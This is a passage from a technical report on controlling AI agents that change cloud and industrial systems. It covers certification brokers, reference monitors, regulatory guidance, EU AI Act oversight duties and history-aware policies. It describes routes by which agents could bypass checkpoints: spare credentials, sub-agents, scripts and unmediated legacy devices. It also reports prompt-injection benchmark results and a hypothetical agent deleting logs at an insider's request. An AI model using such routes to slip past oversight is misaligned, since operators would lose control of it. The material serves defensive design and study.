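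He and Yu compare this to an assurance case, since both link a claim to evidence. A certificate does roughly the same job for one firewall rule as a safety case does for a whole plant. Because the certificate is created when it is used, a weekly change of model doesn't make it obsolete. But whoever writes a safety case has to argue that the rules cover the hazards, while the airlock takes the rules as given. He and Yu say their design can't correct policies that are incomplete, stale or contradictory.

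### What each level requires

| Level | He and Yu's name for it | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Advisory | Diagnostic query | The agent can only read |
| L1 | Manual draft | Batch of restarts | The agent drafts a contract and an operator submits it |
| L2 | Bounded autonomous | Restart of a service that stores no data | The change is local and reversible, and passes the policy engine |
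| L3 | Governed autonomous | Adding machines, rolling back a release | Validator panel and bound evidence |
| L4 | High-stakes autonomous | Firewall change, log export | Validator panel, human signatures and revocation checks |
| L5 | Prohibited | Deleting audit logs | No autonomous execution at all |

The levels mainly rank changes by danger, so the agent's freedom does not rise steadily with the number. An agent needs a person at L1, none at L2 or L3, and several at L4, even though He and Yu call L4 autonomous. Malik's levels at Microsoft instead apply to a category of incident and depend on the agent's record in it. Under He and Yu's levels, the same agent can restart a service by itself and need signatures for a firewall rule a minute later. A policy may move a change to a stricter path, but never to a laxer one than its score, its type or the current emergency requires.

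In the five-step repair of the degraded service, validators alone would review the new machines and the rollback, while the network rule and the log export would also need human signatures. He and Yu do not specify a level for rotating the credentials, so operators would see two or perhaps three requests instead of five. Each request would contain a contract, a summary of the evidence and the validators' votes instead of a transcript of the agent's reasoning. He and Yu expect this to reduce careless approval, but they did not test it and concede that people under pressure may still sign negligent changes.

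The levels suit the water tank less well, because none of the five inputs to the score measures how close a plant is to its limits. An operator could add such an input, but the agent also sends a setting every few minutes, too often for anyone to sign each one. The tank needs a monitor that acts at 8.5 m, and certificates only for rarer actions such as changing that threshold.

### The broker as the only way in

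Before making a change, the broker checks that the airlock signed the certificate, that the certificate has not expired, and that the request matches the contract. It also checks the revocation epoch and the policy version, and compares the live settings with the evidence. Finally, it must obtain a credential limited to this change. In an example from *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026), matching the request to the contract prevents an agent with permission to take a test machine out of service from substituting the name of a production database machine.

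All of this protects the infrastructure only if the infrastructure accepts agents' changes from the broker alone. An agent with its own working credential can skip all seven stages. He and Yu (2026) point out in *Sovereign Execution Broker* that the certificate is then only a record for auditors to read afterwards.

They describe how to meet this condition on two platforms. On AWS, organisation-wide rules block high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker's role or from a temporary session that the broker opened and labelled with the certificate's number. Agents' own roles let them read, collect evidence and submit proposals. On Kubernetes, agents' accounts lack permission to create, update or delete protected resources. Another check blocks any change whose certificate number doesn't match an entry in the broker's ledger.

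Cloud permissions are often too coarse for this. AWS can limit a session to adding rules to one group of firewall rules, but it may not be able to limit the session to port 443. In that case, the request has to pass through a proxy that the broker controls, which checks the port number against the contract. If neither the platform nor a proxy can enforce some part of the contract, the broker refuses the change.

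He and Yu sketch a proof that an untrusted agent can't change production systems without a valid certificate, covering five ways it might try. They need only a few lines to rule out bypassing the broker, because they already assume that agents have no credentials and that the infrastructure refuses everyone outside the authorised path. The logic is sound, but the operator has to make those assumptions true. He and Yu also tested the broker on 1,000 cases of each of nine kinds of fault, including replayed certificates and requests that did not match their contracts. The broker rejected them all, but none of the cases involved an attempt to bypass it.

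### Always invoked, tamper-proof and small

Security engineers have worked on this problem since the early 1970s, when Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972) introduced the reference monitor, a checkpoint between programs and the resources they use. Every access must go through the monitor, which must be tamperproof and small enough for people to verify. Ciliberto and colleagues trace the principle behind the first requirement, complete mediation, to Saltzer and Schroeder (1975).

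Complete mediation is the hardest to establish because it concerns every route except the one the designer built. He and Yu's *KedgeFlow* lists routes including shell credentials, remote sessions, sub-agents, administrators' tools and tokens that one program inherits from another. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds retries and background workers. An operator must find and close each route. Many operators first run a new checkpoint in observation mode, where it logs what it would have refused. According to *ZeroGate*, this can reveal gaps but can't show that the checkpoint prevents anything, so switching to enforcement requires a test of the whole deployment.

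Even a careful developer can overestimate how many paths a check covers. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes an operating-system kernel that checks agents' tool calls. Its author first claimed that the check covered all 123 paths, but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six unchecked paths from ordinary programs into the kernel. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu) reports tests that included three attempts to reach the target directly, all of which failed. The paper says that this does not establish complete mediation, because the tests tried only those routes and the test program itself knew the credential.

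*Kairos* (2026) moves the checkpoint below the level of tool calls. A monitor on tool calls covers only the actions an agent declares. If an agent calls a permitted tool to run a script, the monitor may record the call but miss the connections the script opens. *Kairos* isolates the agent and checks everything that enters or leaves, whichever tool the agent used. It can also hold an effect and release it later, so the decision can wait for more information. This would help with the log export, which otherwise has no fallback, because the operator could still cancel until the monitor releases the file. Holding a valve command at the tank would be much riskier, because the water would keep rising in the meantime.

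Tampering is a particular concern when agents repair the platform that runs the broker checking their actions. He and Yu deployed the broker on a Kubernetes cluster. If agents were repairing that same cluster, an approved network change could accidentally cut the broker off from its database. The broker and its policies should therefore be kept on infrastructure that no agent may change.

He and Yu's broker has about 4,200 lines of code, which a small team could review thoroughly and perhaps verify. But its guarantee also depends on a database, the revocation service and the cloud provider's permission system. Together, these parts are too large to verify, and an operator can't inspect the provider's code.

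The closest case from real operations is the Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe, in which agents hand their repairs to playbooks. It had a clean record without certificates or validator panels, so much of the benefit may come simply from not letting agents make changes themselves.

### Equipment that obeys any sender

Older plant equipment can't check whether a command came from a broker. Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that is still common in industry, originally had no way to check who sent a command. A controller that uses the original version will move a valve for any machine on its network that sends a correctly formed message. In He and Yu's proof, the infrastructure refuses commands from outside the authorised path, which this controller can't do.

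Their rule about proxies suggests a way around this. The operator can connect the valve controller only to a gateway. The gateway accepts authenticated requests from the broker, compares the setting with the contract and then sends the Modbus command. Readings can travel to the agent over a one-way link, so the agent knows the water level but cannot send commands back. Complete mediation then depends on the wiring instead of the device.

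The gateway protects the valve only while there is no other route to it. A supplier's modem for remote maintenance, or a laptop that a technician connects to both the office and the plant network, would open one. Anyone already on the plant side of the gateway also keeps full control. Legacy devices can therefore meet the first requirement against the agent, but not against everyone, and only if somebody keeps checking for new connections. The plant is easier than the cloud in one respect, because a valve takes one kind of command with one number in it, so its gateway can be much smaller than a broker that has to interpret hundreds of cloud operations.

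A gateway can also fail. He and Yu acknowledge that the broker is a single point of failure, because an outage blocks every change by every agent. On a cloud platform, engineers can then use separate emergency credentials. At the tank, an outage leaves the valve in its last position and the water flowing, so the float switch and the shut-off valve must work without the broker. None of He and Yu's tests involved plant equipment.

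### What an operator still has to trust

He and Yu divide the parts of their design into those that must work correctly and those that may fail. The following table shows this division and adds what remains when each part fails.

| Part | Trusted? | If it fails | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | No | It proposes harmful changes or floods the reviewers with requests | All the later checks |
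| Validators | No | They vote for an unsafe change | Vetoes, the other validators and, at L4, people |
| Evidence sources | Only for certain statements | They supply false evidence with a valid signature | Reviewers who notice a contradiction |
| Consequence scorer | No | It rates a dangerous change as minor | The written rules |
| Policy engine and its rules | Yes | They permit too much | Validators and people, if the level calls for them |
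| Airlock and its signing key | Yes | An attacker can certify any change | A new key, once somebody notices |
| Revocation controller | Yes | Withdrawn certificates still look current | The end of the period of validity |
| Broker | Yes | It makes changes without approval | The limits on its own credentials |
| Ledger | Yes | Nobody can reliably reconstruct a decision | Backups |

He and Yu put the consequence scorer outside the trusted parts, along with the compiler that turns requests into contracts. The scorer seems to belong inside, because in practice an operator has to trust it about as much as the airlock. A compiler mistake is fairly visible because the reviewers examine the same contract that the broker will run, but a scoring mistake can let an action skip the reviewers altogether. If the scorer had rated the deletion in the backup case L2, only the policy engine would have examined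 it, and the agent had permission to delete.

Combining the two approaches also creates new targets. He and Yu say that an attacker who takes over the signing keys, the ledger or the broker defeats all the guarantees. If the rules are bad, an undesirable change can get through without an attack. In one test for *KedgeFlow*, they deliberately used a policy that was too permissive, and such a change passed every check and took effect.

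Like plain action certification, the design can't respond when the agent fails to propose a necessary action. System-level assurance, as He and Yu use the term, covers the conditions behind an approval, while Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis also covers actions that nobody requested. An operator who wants the benefits of both would have to do the hazard analysis first and derive the policies from it. Some of the resulting requirements would belong in the airlock, and others in monitors and shut-off devices that work without it.

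### What the prototype measured

He and Yu built a prototype and ran it on one workstation. They wrote 500 contracts: 200 for cloud infrastructure, 150 for software releases and 150 for handling data. Three engineers independently labelled each contract with the correct decision, the correct review path and whether it was safe, and settled disagreements by discussion and majority vote. The prototype processed the set five times, for a total of 2,500 attempts. Approval required two votes from a panel of three validators, and a security validator had a veto. The evidence came from recorded or synthetic data, and the changes were simulated.

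The prototype admitted unsafe changes at a rate of 0.4%, but He and Yu don't say what this is a percentage of. If it refers to all 2,500 attempts, the prototype admitted ten unsafe changes, perhaps the same two contracts in each of the five runs. An operator would rather know the share of unsafe proposals that got through, which could be much higher. If a fifth of the contracts were unsafe, those ten would be 2% of the unsafe attempts.

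The choice of review path matched the engineers' labels for 96.8% of the 500 contracts, or all but 16. The direction of these disagreements matters more than their number, because sending a harmless restart to the validators usually adds less than half a second, whereas a firewall change sent only to the policy engine loses most of its protection. He and Yu don't report how many disagreements went each way. The prototype needed 68.2% fewer human approvals than a queue in which people approve everything. That would leave about 159 of the 500 contracts for people to sign, which is still a lot of work if agents propose hundreds of changes a day.

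None of these figures shows that the combination is safer than action certification alone, so the case for that rests on argument. He and Yu list Semantic Quorum Assurance without the Sovereign Assurance Boundary as a baseline, along with static rules, human approval and several others, but report results only for their full design. The 0.4% rate can't be compared with the 0.3% from the earlier experiment, because the two tests used different cases and panels, and the earlier figure counts only unsafe changes.

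Their description of the baseline also makes the gap look wider than it is. They say that Semantic Quorum Assurance alone lacks evidence binding, revocation and separation between proposing and executing. But in their earlier paper, validators sign a fingerprint of the evidence along with the current epoch, and only the execution gate can change the infrastructure. The second paper clearly adds the policy version, the human signatures, the autonomy levels and the record of outcomes. Both papers are preprints by the same two authors, who defined action certification, designed the combination and chose the tests for each.

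Other researchers have arrived at similar designs. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system that looks only at the points where it might block something loses the context linking decisions. In *OpenAgentFlow*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a checkpoint for phone and office tasks that keeps a shared memory of what every agent has seen. If one agent looks up a phone number in the contacts and another later puts it in an email, the checkpoint can recognise the number without relying on either agent's account. It applies written rules first, then checks where the data came from, and sends only unclear or high-risk cases for further review.

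On a public benchmark of 1,220 cases, this system caught 96.59% of the unsafe actions and interfered with 1.96% of the safe ones. A public benchmark is better evidence than the designers' own test set, but this one covers office work instead of infrastructure. The guarantee again excludes actions that bypass the checkpoint. The figures also describe the combined system as a whole, so they don't measure what the combination adds. Measuring that would require running the same panel with and without the surrounding checks, on cases that include outdated policies, forged evidence and agents with a spare credential.

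## What governments and regulators ask of operators

Official bodies want operators both to have a person approve certain actions and to assure the system around the agent. Most of what they have published is advice. The European Union's AI Act is law, but its duties for critical infrastructure don't apply until December 2027.

Cyber security agencies have written three relevant guides. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which covers AI in physical plant, with other US agencies and those of six allied countries. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers agents in ordinary IT systems. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust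 Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) covers access to plant equipment in general. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) also commissioned a report from the safety consultancy Adelard, *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026).

### Which actions need a person

ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to require a person's approval before an agent carries out a high-impact action, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. Designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, never the agent. In He and Yu's backup case, the agent treated the deletion as clearing out old files, so it might well not have asked for approval. A rule requiring a person to approve every deletion on the backup volume would have given someone the chance to stop it.

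The agencies also describe an imaginary agent that installs security patches and is asked by an insider to patch every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both. The agencies would require a person to review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, whereas He and Yu would not let an agent delete audit logs at all.

The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. These two tiers closely resemble He and Yu's levels L3 and L4. The suggestion gives validator panels some official support, but the agencies offer no evidence of how well panels judge.

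The same guide recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Read strictly, that would leave few high-impact actions to approve. The two recommendations are consistent if approval is meant to catch an agent that strays beyond its task, and the agencies do want controls that stop agents from moving from low-risk to riskier work. On this reading, an operator who lets an agent change production firewalls has already gone beyond the advice, even if a person approves every change.

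CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in physical plant. They expect these models to be used mainly in the business network, perhaps on data exported from the plant, while simpler predictive models run closer to the machines. They also advise operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop.

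That doesn't have to mean approving every command. If the AI only makes recommendations, operators can put them through the plant's existing procedure for changes. If it changes the control logic directly, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to determine when a person steps in. At the water tank, the agent could then set the valve by itself until the water passed a warning mark. This is closer to run-time assurance than to action certification.

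### Access, monitoring and fallback

ASD's ACSC and its partners want agents to have the fewest privileges their task requires, with credentials for high-impact actions issued only when needed. A central policy decision point should check every request. The agencies warn against checking permissions only at start-up, because an attacker who later takes over part of the system can exploit the earlier approval. Agents should also be unable to change their own privileges.

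A plant may not be able to check every request this way. A zero trust network gives nothing access merely because it is already inside, and keeps checking identity, context and risk. In the zero trust guide, CISA and its partners say that applying IT-focused zero trust measures across the board in plants is neither reasonable nor feasible, because much of the equipment is old and has to run almost continuously. They recommend layered controls instead, including dividing the network into segments. For AI, the December guide recommends sending data out of the plant without giving the AI a standing connection back in. An agent with no way into the plant can't send it commands, so there are none to approve.

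CISA and its partners tell plant operators to log the inputs and outputs of each AI component under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. Otherwise, an agent that borrows an administrator's permissions, as Microsoft's can, would be hard to distinguish from the administrator. ASD's ACSC and its partners add that operators should monitor the agent's internal processes, prevent it from writing to the logs, and use several independent monitors to compare its reports with system logs. But plant equipment often produces few logs, as the zero trust guide acknowledges, so plant operators may have to rely more on measurements of the physical process.

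The guides differ most on what should happen when something goes wrong. For IT, ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that an uncertain agent stop and refer the matter to a person. Stopping works for the log export, but an agent controlling the tank may leave the valve open if it stops.

The December guide applies better to the tank. It recommends a fallback to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds for when the plant must switch. Operators should update their existing safety procedures to cover the ways the AI can fail. They also need to keep their manual skills, because people who rely heavily on AI may forget how to run the plant without it. CISA and its partners suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses.

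### Evidence about the whole system

CISA and its partners want operators to try an AI system on test equipment, and then on realistic systems that aren't in production, before using it in a working plant. Operators should know how often it misses a real fault and how often it raises a false alarm, and compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a pump has a fault on one day in 1,000 and the software raises a false alarm on 1% of the other days. Staff would see about ten false alarms for every real fault and might start to ignore the alarms.

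Such tests are harder to design for agents. According to ASD's ACSC and its partners, evaluations of agent security can be sensitive to small changes in meaning and only partly reflect real use. They conclude that the resulting gaps can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Their guide has the most detailed advice on approving actions, but they also consider it insufficient to analyse each component separately. They recommend STPA, Leveson and Thomas's hazard analysis method, which is one of the main methods of system assurance.

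Adelard's report more explicitly recommends that nuclear operators consider the entire "AI-modulated system" before they analyse the hazards of the AI component. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, Adelard finds an opaque, loosely specified component hard to assure on its own. The report describes monitors that limit what the AI does and ways to recover from faults. It also expects people to do more than sign approvals, since they may have to diagnose an AI's characteristic faults as they emerge.

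Adelard mostly assumes that the model stops learning before deployment. If it kept learning, the operator would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour was safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Malik's level 4 agents at Microsoft, which may refine their own procedures, would raise a similar problem.

Adelard proposes the system approach for cases where the surrounding system can accept or accommodate the AI's unreliability, so it doesn't help much if the plant's safety depends on the AI being right. The report also isn't fully independent support for Bloomfield and Rushby's argument, because Robin Bloomfield co-founded Adelard.

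None of these documents creates a legal duty. CISA and its partners state in the December guide that everything done under it is voluntary. The zero trust guide gives recommendations, mainly for US government organisations. ASD's ACSC and its partners call human oversight an essential prerequisite, but this too is general advice. Adelard is a consultancy, and its recommendations are not the regulator's. British nuclear operators do have a related duty, though, because their site licences require a safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

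Operators can give some of this guidance legal force through their contracts. CISA and its partners suggest requiring suppliers to disclose the AI in their products, report signs that it can give improper advice, and let the operator switch AI features off. For the tank, such a contract could bar a valve supplier from adding an AI feature in an update without telling the water company.

### The AI Act

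The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies its strictest general duties to "high-risk" systems. According to *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), these include safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one whose failure may endanger health, safety or property.

The agent at the water tank probably qualifies as a safety component, because a wrong setting can flood homes, but an agent that restarts web servers may not. The Act's preamble lists systems that monitor water pressure and systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres as examples of safety components. Many agents that now repair cloud services could therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, even when an outage would be expensive.

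Three articles bear most directly on how to assure an agent:

| Article | What it requires of a high-risk system |
|---|---|
| 9, risk management | A process that runs throughout the system's life. The provider identifies foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, takes measures against them, tests the system and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 12, record-keeping | The ability to record events automatically, so that people can identify risky situations and monitor the system in use |
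| 14, human oversight | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, override its output and bring it to a halt in a safe state |

The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months.

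Article 9 requires a form of system assurance, but not the structured argument of a safety case. Article 14 requires that the system can halt safely, so a button that only switches off the agent is not enough. At the tank, something else must be able to close the valve once the agent is off. But as Sharma and Pursiainen point out, the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

These duties would have applied to critical infrastructure from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the law took effect on July 27 and moved the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The first date applies to critical infrastructure and the second to AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as machinery.

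### Does Article 14 require evidence for every action?

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on the European Commission's Futurium forum, argues that oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act has to work, and leave evidence, at the level of each action. This is one author's reading of the law. The post contrasts an agent with a classifier, which takes in a document and returns a label. Tests before release can show an operator a good deal about a classifier, but they can't cover every action an agent might take. Article 14 requires effective oversight while a system is in use, and an agent in use acts one tool call at a time.

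The system would have to permit each consequential action, refuse it or send it to a person, and record the reason. It would also estimate the action's risk and how uncertain that estimate is. An estimate of 0.4 calls for more caution if the risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85 than if it could only be between 0.35 and 0.45. The records would be tamper-evident, and the system would recalibrate its estimates as outcomes came in. The post presents these measures as necessary, though not sufficient, for compliance, and points readers to an open-source tool that implements them.

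Remy Wehrung objected in the comments that the first question is why anyone gave the agent its permissions. Wehrung argued that whoever lets one agent read, export and delete data should have to justify granting those powers together. Wehrung also worried about excessive control, and noted that regulators don't supervise banks by reviewing every keystroke. Henri Sirkkavaara, defending the post, replied that banks do score every transaction for risk and send a small fraction to people for review. Sirkkavaara added that without a record of what the agent did, outsiders have only the operator's word that its permissions were reasonable. The two came to largely agree that operators should be accountable both for the permissions they grant an agent and for what it does with them.

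The text of the Act supports part of the argument. Article 14 applies while the system is in use, and the people overseeing it must be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, which they can't do if they see only a monthly summary. The oversight measures must also fit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so a powerful agent may well need closer oversight than a classifier.

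But being able to intervene in any action doesn't mean having to record a decision about every one. Article 14 requires separate confirmation of individual results only for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. These are also the only systems for which Article 12 sets minimum contents for the records of each use. The lawmakers could have written similar rules for water or electricity, but they didn't. The Act doesn't mention uncertainty ranges or tamper-evident logs either, and *Article 14 at runtime* acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

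The post also treats Article 14 as a duty on deployers, but the article mainly concerns how the provider designs the system. The deployer's duties are in Article 26. For high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, the Act lets the provider assess its own compliance without a notified body (an independent organisation that checks compliance), but the post expects deployers to justify their arrangements to one.

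Evidence for each action is therefore a sensible way to meet Articles 12 and 14, especially for an agent that can change production systems, but the text allows other ways. At the tank, a continuous record of the water level, the valve settings and every human intervention might satisfy both articles without a separate decision on each setting. Technical standards could settle the matter, but the post found none in preparation specifically on individual actions at run time.

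### Matching oversight to the consequences

Sharma and Pursiainen offer a way to decide how closely people should supervise AI in infrastructure. They distinguish four modes of oversight and choose among them based on factors such as the complexity of the task, the risk, the consequences of an error and the time available. The tank examples are this report's own illustrations.

| Mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | Example at the tank |
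|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing in routine operation | Balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds | An automatic shut-off just before an overflow |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | The agent sets the valve while the shift operator watches |
| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring or reconfiguring a service | The agent proposes a new alarm threshold |
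| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules | Crises and disaster recovery | Managers decide which districts get water in a shortage |

Only the third mode has a person certify each action. The others rely on limits, monitoring and fallbacks, so an operator who followed the scheme would need both approaches in the same plant.

Sharma and Pursiainen also match the modes to sectors. In healthcare, a human should approve actions by default, because errors can kill. In energy, people should watch or approve, and take command in a large outage. For space systems, where communication is slow, routine operation can be fully automatic. In water and digital infrastructure, people should watch routine inspections and approve any intervention that affects safety or continuity of service. Under that rule, a person would have to approve nearly every step of the five-step cloud repair. But their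 sector guidance is for robots that inspect pipes, towers and undersea cables, so applying it to software agents is an extrapolation.

The severity of the consequences can't settle the choice alone. A cascading failure on a power grid can be disastrous, yet Sharma and Pursiainen assign its prevention to the fully automatic mode because people are too slow. There is no time for approval, so they accept this only if the system's design and safeguards assure its safety. Among other standards, they cite ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that covers the use of conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment.

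Even where there is time, waiting for a person has a cost. The tank's monitor can wait until 8.5 m because nobody has to approve the closure. Suppose a person must, and needs four minutes to understand the alarm and three to get permission. With those seven minutes added to the earlier calculation, the alarm must sound at

10.0 − 0.5 × (1 + 4 + 3 + 2) = 5.0 m

The water company would lose the use of another 3.5 m of storage, or have to accept a risk of overflow.

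Sharma and Pursiainen expect systems to switch between modes as conditions change, but don't specify what should trigger a switch. They haven't tested their proposed framework in a working plant. They also acknowledge that stress and too much information impair people's judgement in a crisis, which is when their scheme gives people the most responsibility. They therefore call for substantial investment in simulations and exercises. For the tank, these would have to include taking over from the agent when the water is already rising.

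## Whether approved actions can add up to harm

Supporters of assuring the whole system object that a series of actions can cause harm even if an operator has every consequential action approved and each one deserved its approval. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, He and Yu use this objection to justify their system-level checks. They write that opening a firewall, widening a role, rolling back a service and exporting logs can together cause an outage or a security failure, but they don't explain how. The five-step repair of the degraded service, with some invented details added, shows one way this could happen.

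### The five steps together

Suppose the service takes customers' orders. Requests normally pass through a gateway, which has failed. The agent is trying to restore ordering and find the cause of the failure.

| Step | What the request and evidence show | Why approval is reasonable | What the step leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Change a network rule | The gateway is down, and the rule opens one encrypted port on the servers | Customers can't order, and deleting the rule undoes the change | Anyone on the internet can reach the servers directly |
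| 2. Add machines | Orders are queuing, and the budget has room | The operator can remove the machines later | More servers have the open port |
| 3. Rotate the database credentials | The old password has locked after too many failed logins | The service can't work without a valid password | Every server holds a password that works |
| 4. Roll back a release | Errors began with the latest release, and the previous one ran for months | This is a standard response to a bad release | The servers have an old flaw that lets visitors read their settings |
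| 5. Export diagnostic logs | A scan finds no personal data, and the recipient is an approved supplier | Engineers need help to find the cause | A list of the servers and their software is outside the company |

After step 4, an attacker can reach a server, use the flaw to read its settings and take a working database password. The flaw did little harm before because the gateway blocked requests that exploited it. The network rule was reasonable while the servers ran the newer release, and the rollback would have been reasonable behind a working gateway.

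However, a good check on step 4 could have prevented the break-in. The open port and the flaw both existed by then, so a validator with the current network settings and a list of known flaws would have had enough information. The validators in Semantic Quorum Assurance receive a copy of the relevant system state, so the result depends on whether somebody thought firewall rules were relevant to a rollback, and on when the panel reviewed it. If the panel approved all five contracts at the start, the port was still closed at that point.

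Other harms can't be detected from the present state alone. Suppose the agent reads some customer records while it tests the database, and later asks to send a report to the supplier. Reading a record doesn't change it, so the servers, network rules and database are the same as if the agent had read only error counts. A checker can treat the two cases differently only if it has a record of what the agent did earlier.

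### Rules on states and rules on histories

A predicate is a function that returns true or false. A rule on single actions is a predicate over the current state s and the proposed action a:

p(s, a)

A rule on sequences is a predicate over the whole history h and the proposed action:

q(h, a), where h = (s₀, a₁, s₁, …, aₙ, sₙ)

Here s₀ is the state at the start, a₁ is the first action, s₁ is the state after it, and so on.

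Rules on sequences of actions can express more than rules on single actions. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from sending anything to a supplier after it has read customer records. Suppose one agent has read the records and another hasn't, but both reach the same state s and propose the same message a. The single-action rule p depends only on s and a, so it must give the same result for both agents, while the sequence rule q also takes earlier actions into account and can block the first agent's message but allow the second's.

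He and Yu's admission test takes one contract, its evidence and the current state as inputs, so it evaluates each action separately. Their ledger stores earlier certificates, but the test doesn't use them. An operator could include a summary of earlier actions in the evidence, but He and Yu describe only evidence such as telemetry, settings and incident tickets. Their design therefore does not yet solve the problem they use to justify it, which is that approved actions can add up to harm.

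A defender of action certification can reply that the checker only needs a memory. If m is what the checker stores, the rule becomes p(s, m, a), which still judges one action at a time. In principle, this can handle any rule that depends on the history, because m could be the entire history. For the rule about suppliers, m can be a single bit, initially 0 and set to 1 when the agent reads a customer record.

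### Policies on paths

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, turn this reply into a general framework, which they call "policies on paths". Each policy is a function:

π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The framework gives the probability that a proposed step would violate the policy, based on four inputs: the agent (A), its path so far (P), the proposed step (s*) and a record shared by all the organisation's agents (Σ). Access control is the special case that leaves out P and Σ and returns only 0 or 1. Instructions in a prompt don't fit the framework, because they make bad paths less likely without checking any step.

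The checker can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading it each time. The summary might include the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has touched, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far. In one example policy, the score for sending data outside is that sensitivity level divided by the top of the scale, so an agent that has read data up to level 3 on a scale that goes up to 4 would score 0.75.

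But a summary can omit something important. Another example policy blocks a high-risk agent's external actions unless its path includes a human approval. As worded, an approval for a harmless status message would also satisfy the rule for a later log export. Tying each approval to one execution contract avoids this mistake, so a record of past approvals is a poor substitute for approving the action itself.

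Kaptein and colleagues combine the policies' scores into one:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₖ)

If ten policies each return 0.1, v is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The checker might therefore stop an action that no single policy would have stopped, which the authors acknowledge as an open problem. The formula also treats the policies as independent, although several may be reacting to the same fact. The paper reports no experiments. It describes a product from the authors' company, Kyvvu, whose scores are severity ratings and not yet measured probabilities.

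### Listing forbidden combinations

Muruaga (2026) proposes and tests a simpler method in *Bounded Agents*. People list pairs of action types that may not both occur in a session, such as reading confidential data and sending a message outside the company. Software outside the model records which types the agent has used and blocks any action that would complete a pair. The list can also include longer sequences in a fixed order. For example, a three-part rule can block an agent from reading a document, copying it into another file and then sending that file to a colleague, even though these actions complete no forbidden pair. One precedent is the Brewer-Nash model, also called the Chinese Wall, in which a person's access to some files depends on which conflicting files they have already opened.

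Muruaga proves that if each outcome the operator wants to prevent requires both types of action in at least one listed pair, then no sequence of admitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. To produce one, the agent would have to perform both actions in a listed pair, but the software would refuse the later action because the earlier one would already be on record.

The theorem requires a complete list of restricted combinations, a checker that handles one action at a time, and a list that stays fixed during the session. It covers only combinations that somebody has listed, so it guarantees that the software enforces the list but not that the list is right. If a declared task needs both actions in a restricted pair, it can also lift that restriction before the session begins, and the guarantee then covers only the remaining pairs.

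Muruaga's test on InjecAgent shows how much a gap in the list matters. InjecAgent is a public set of 1,054 cases in which an agent encounters planted instructions to use a harmful tool. Muruaga assumed that the agent obeyed and measured how many of the attacks the software let through.

| Protection | Data theft that succeeded | Direct harm that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Complete list | 0% | 60.4% |
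| List with one pair removed | 39.9% | 82.0% |

Removing one pair from the list of forbidden combinations let through two-fifths of the thefts. Direct harm remained common even with the complete list, because a single permitted action was enough to cause it.

Muruaga also used AgentDojo, a benchmark of short office, banking, travel and chat tasks. Each of the 609 tests paired a task with an attack and inserted the attacker's tool call straight after the agent's first legitimate one. Without protection, between 75% and 100% of the attempts to steal data or money succeeded, depending on the type of task. Protection stopped all of these attempts, but 18 attacks of other kinds still succeeded, four of them because the list of forbidden sequences did not include reading and then deleting.

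Adding that pair would be a bad idea for an infrastructure agent. An agent that clears out old backups has to read the directory before it deletes anything, so the rule would stop it from doing its job. The agent that misread "active" also read and then deleted, and a rule about types of action would apply equally to its mistake and to a correct deletion. Forbidding network changes and rollbacks in the same session would have prevented the break-in at the order service, but it would also block many good repairs.

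### Sequences that depend on data

A finer rule can depend on what the agent learned at each step. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that does this. For each task, a language model writes a policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads anything an attacker could have planted. The policy specifies which sequences of tool calls are allowed, and software checks each call against it.

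If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from Acme, the agent must first read the list of invoices. It can then pay only Acme, and only an amount on the list. If the task is to carry out a to-do list on a web page, nobody can write the whole policy in advance, so the engine leaves a gap that the language model fills in after the agent has fetched the page.

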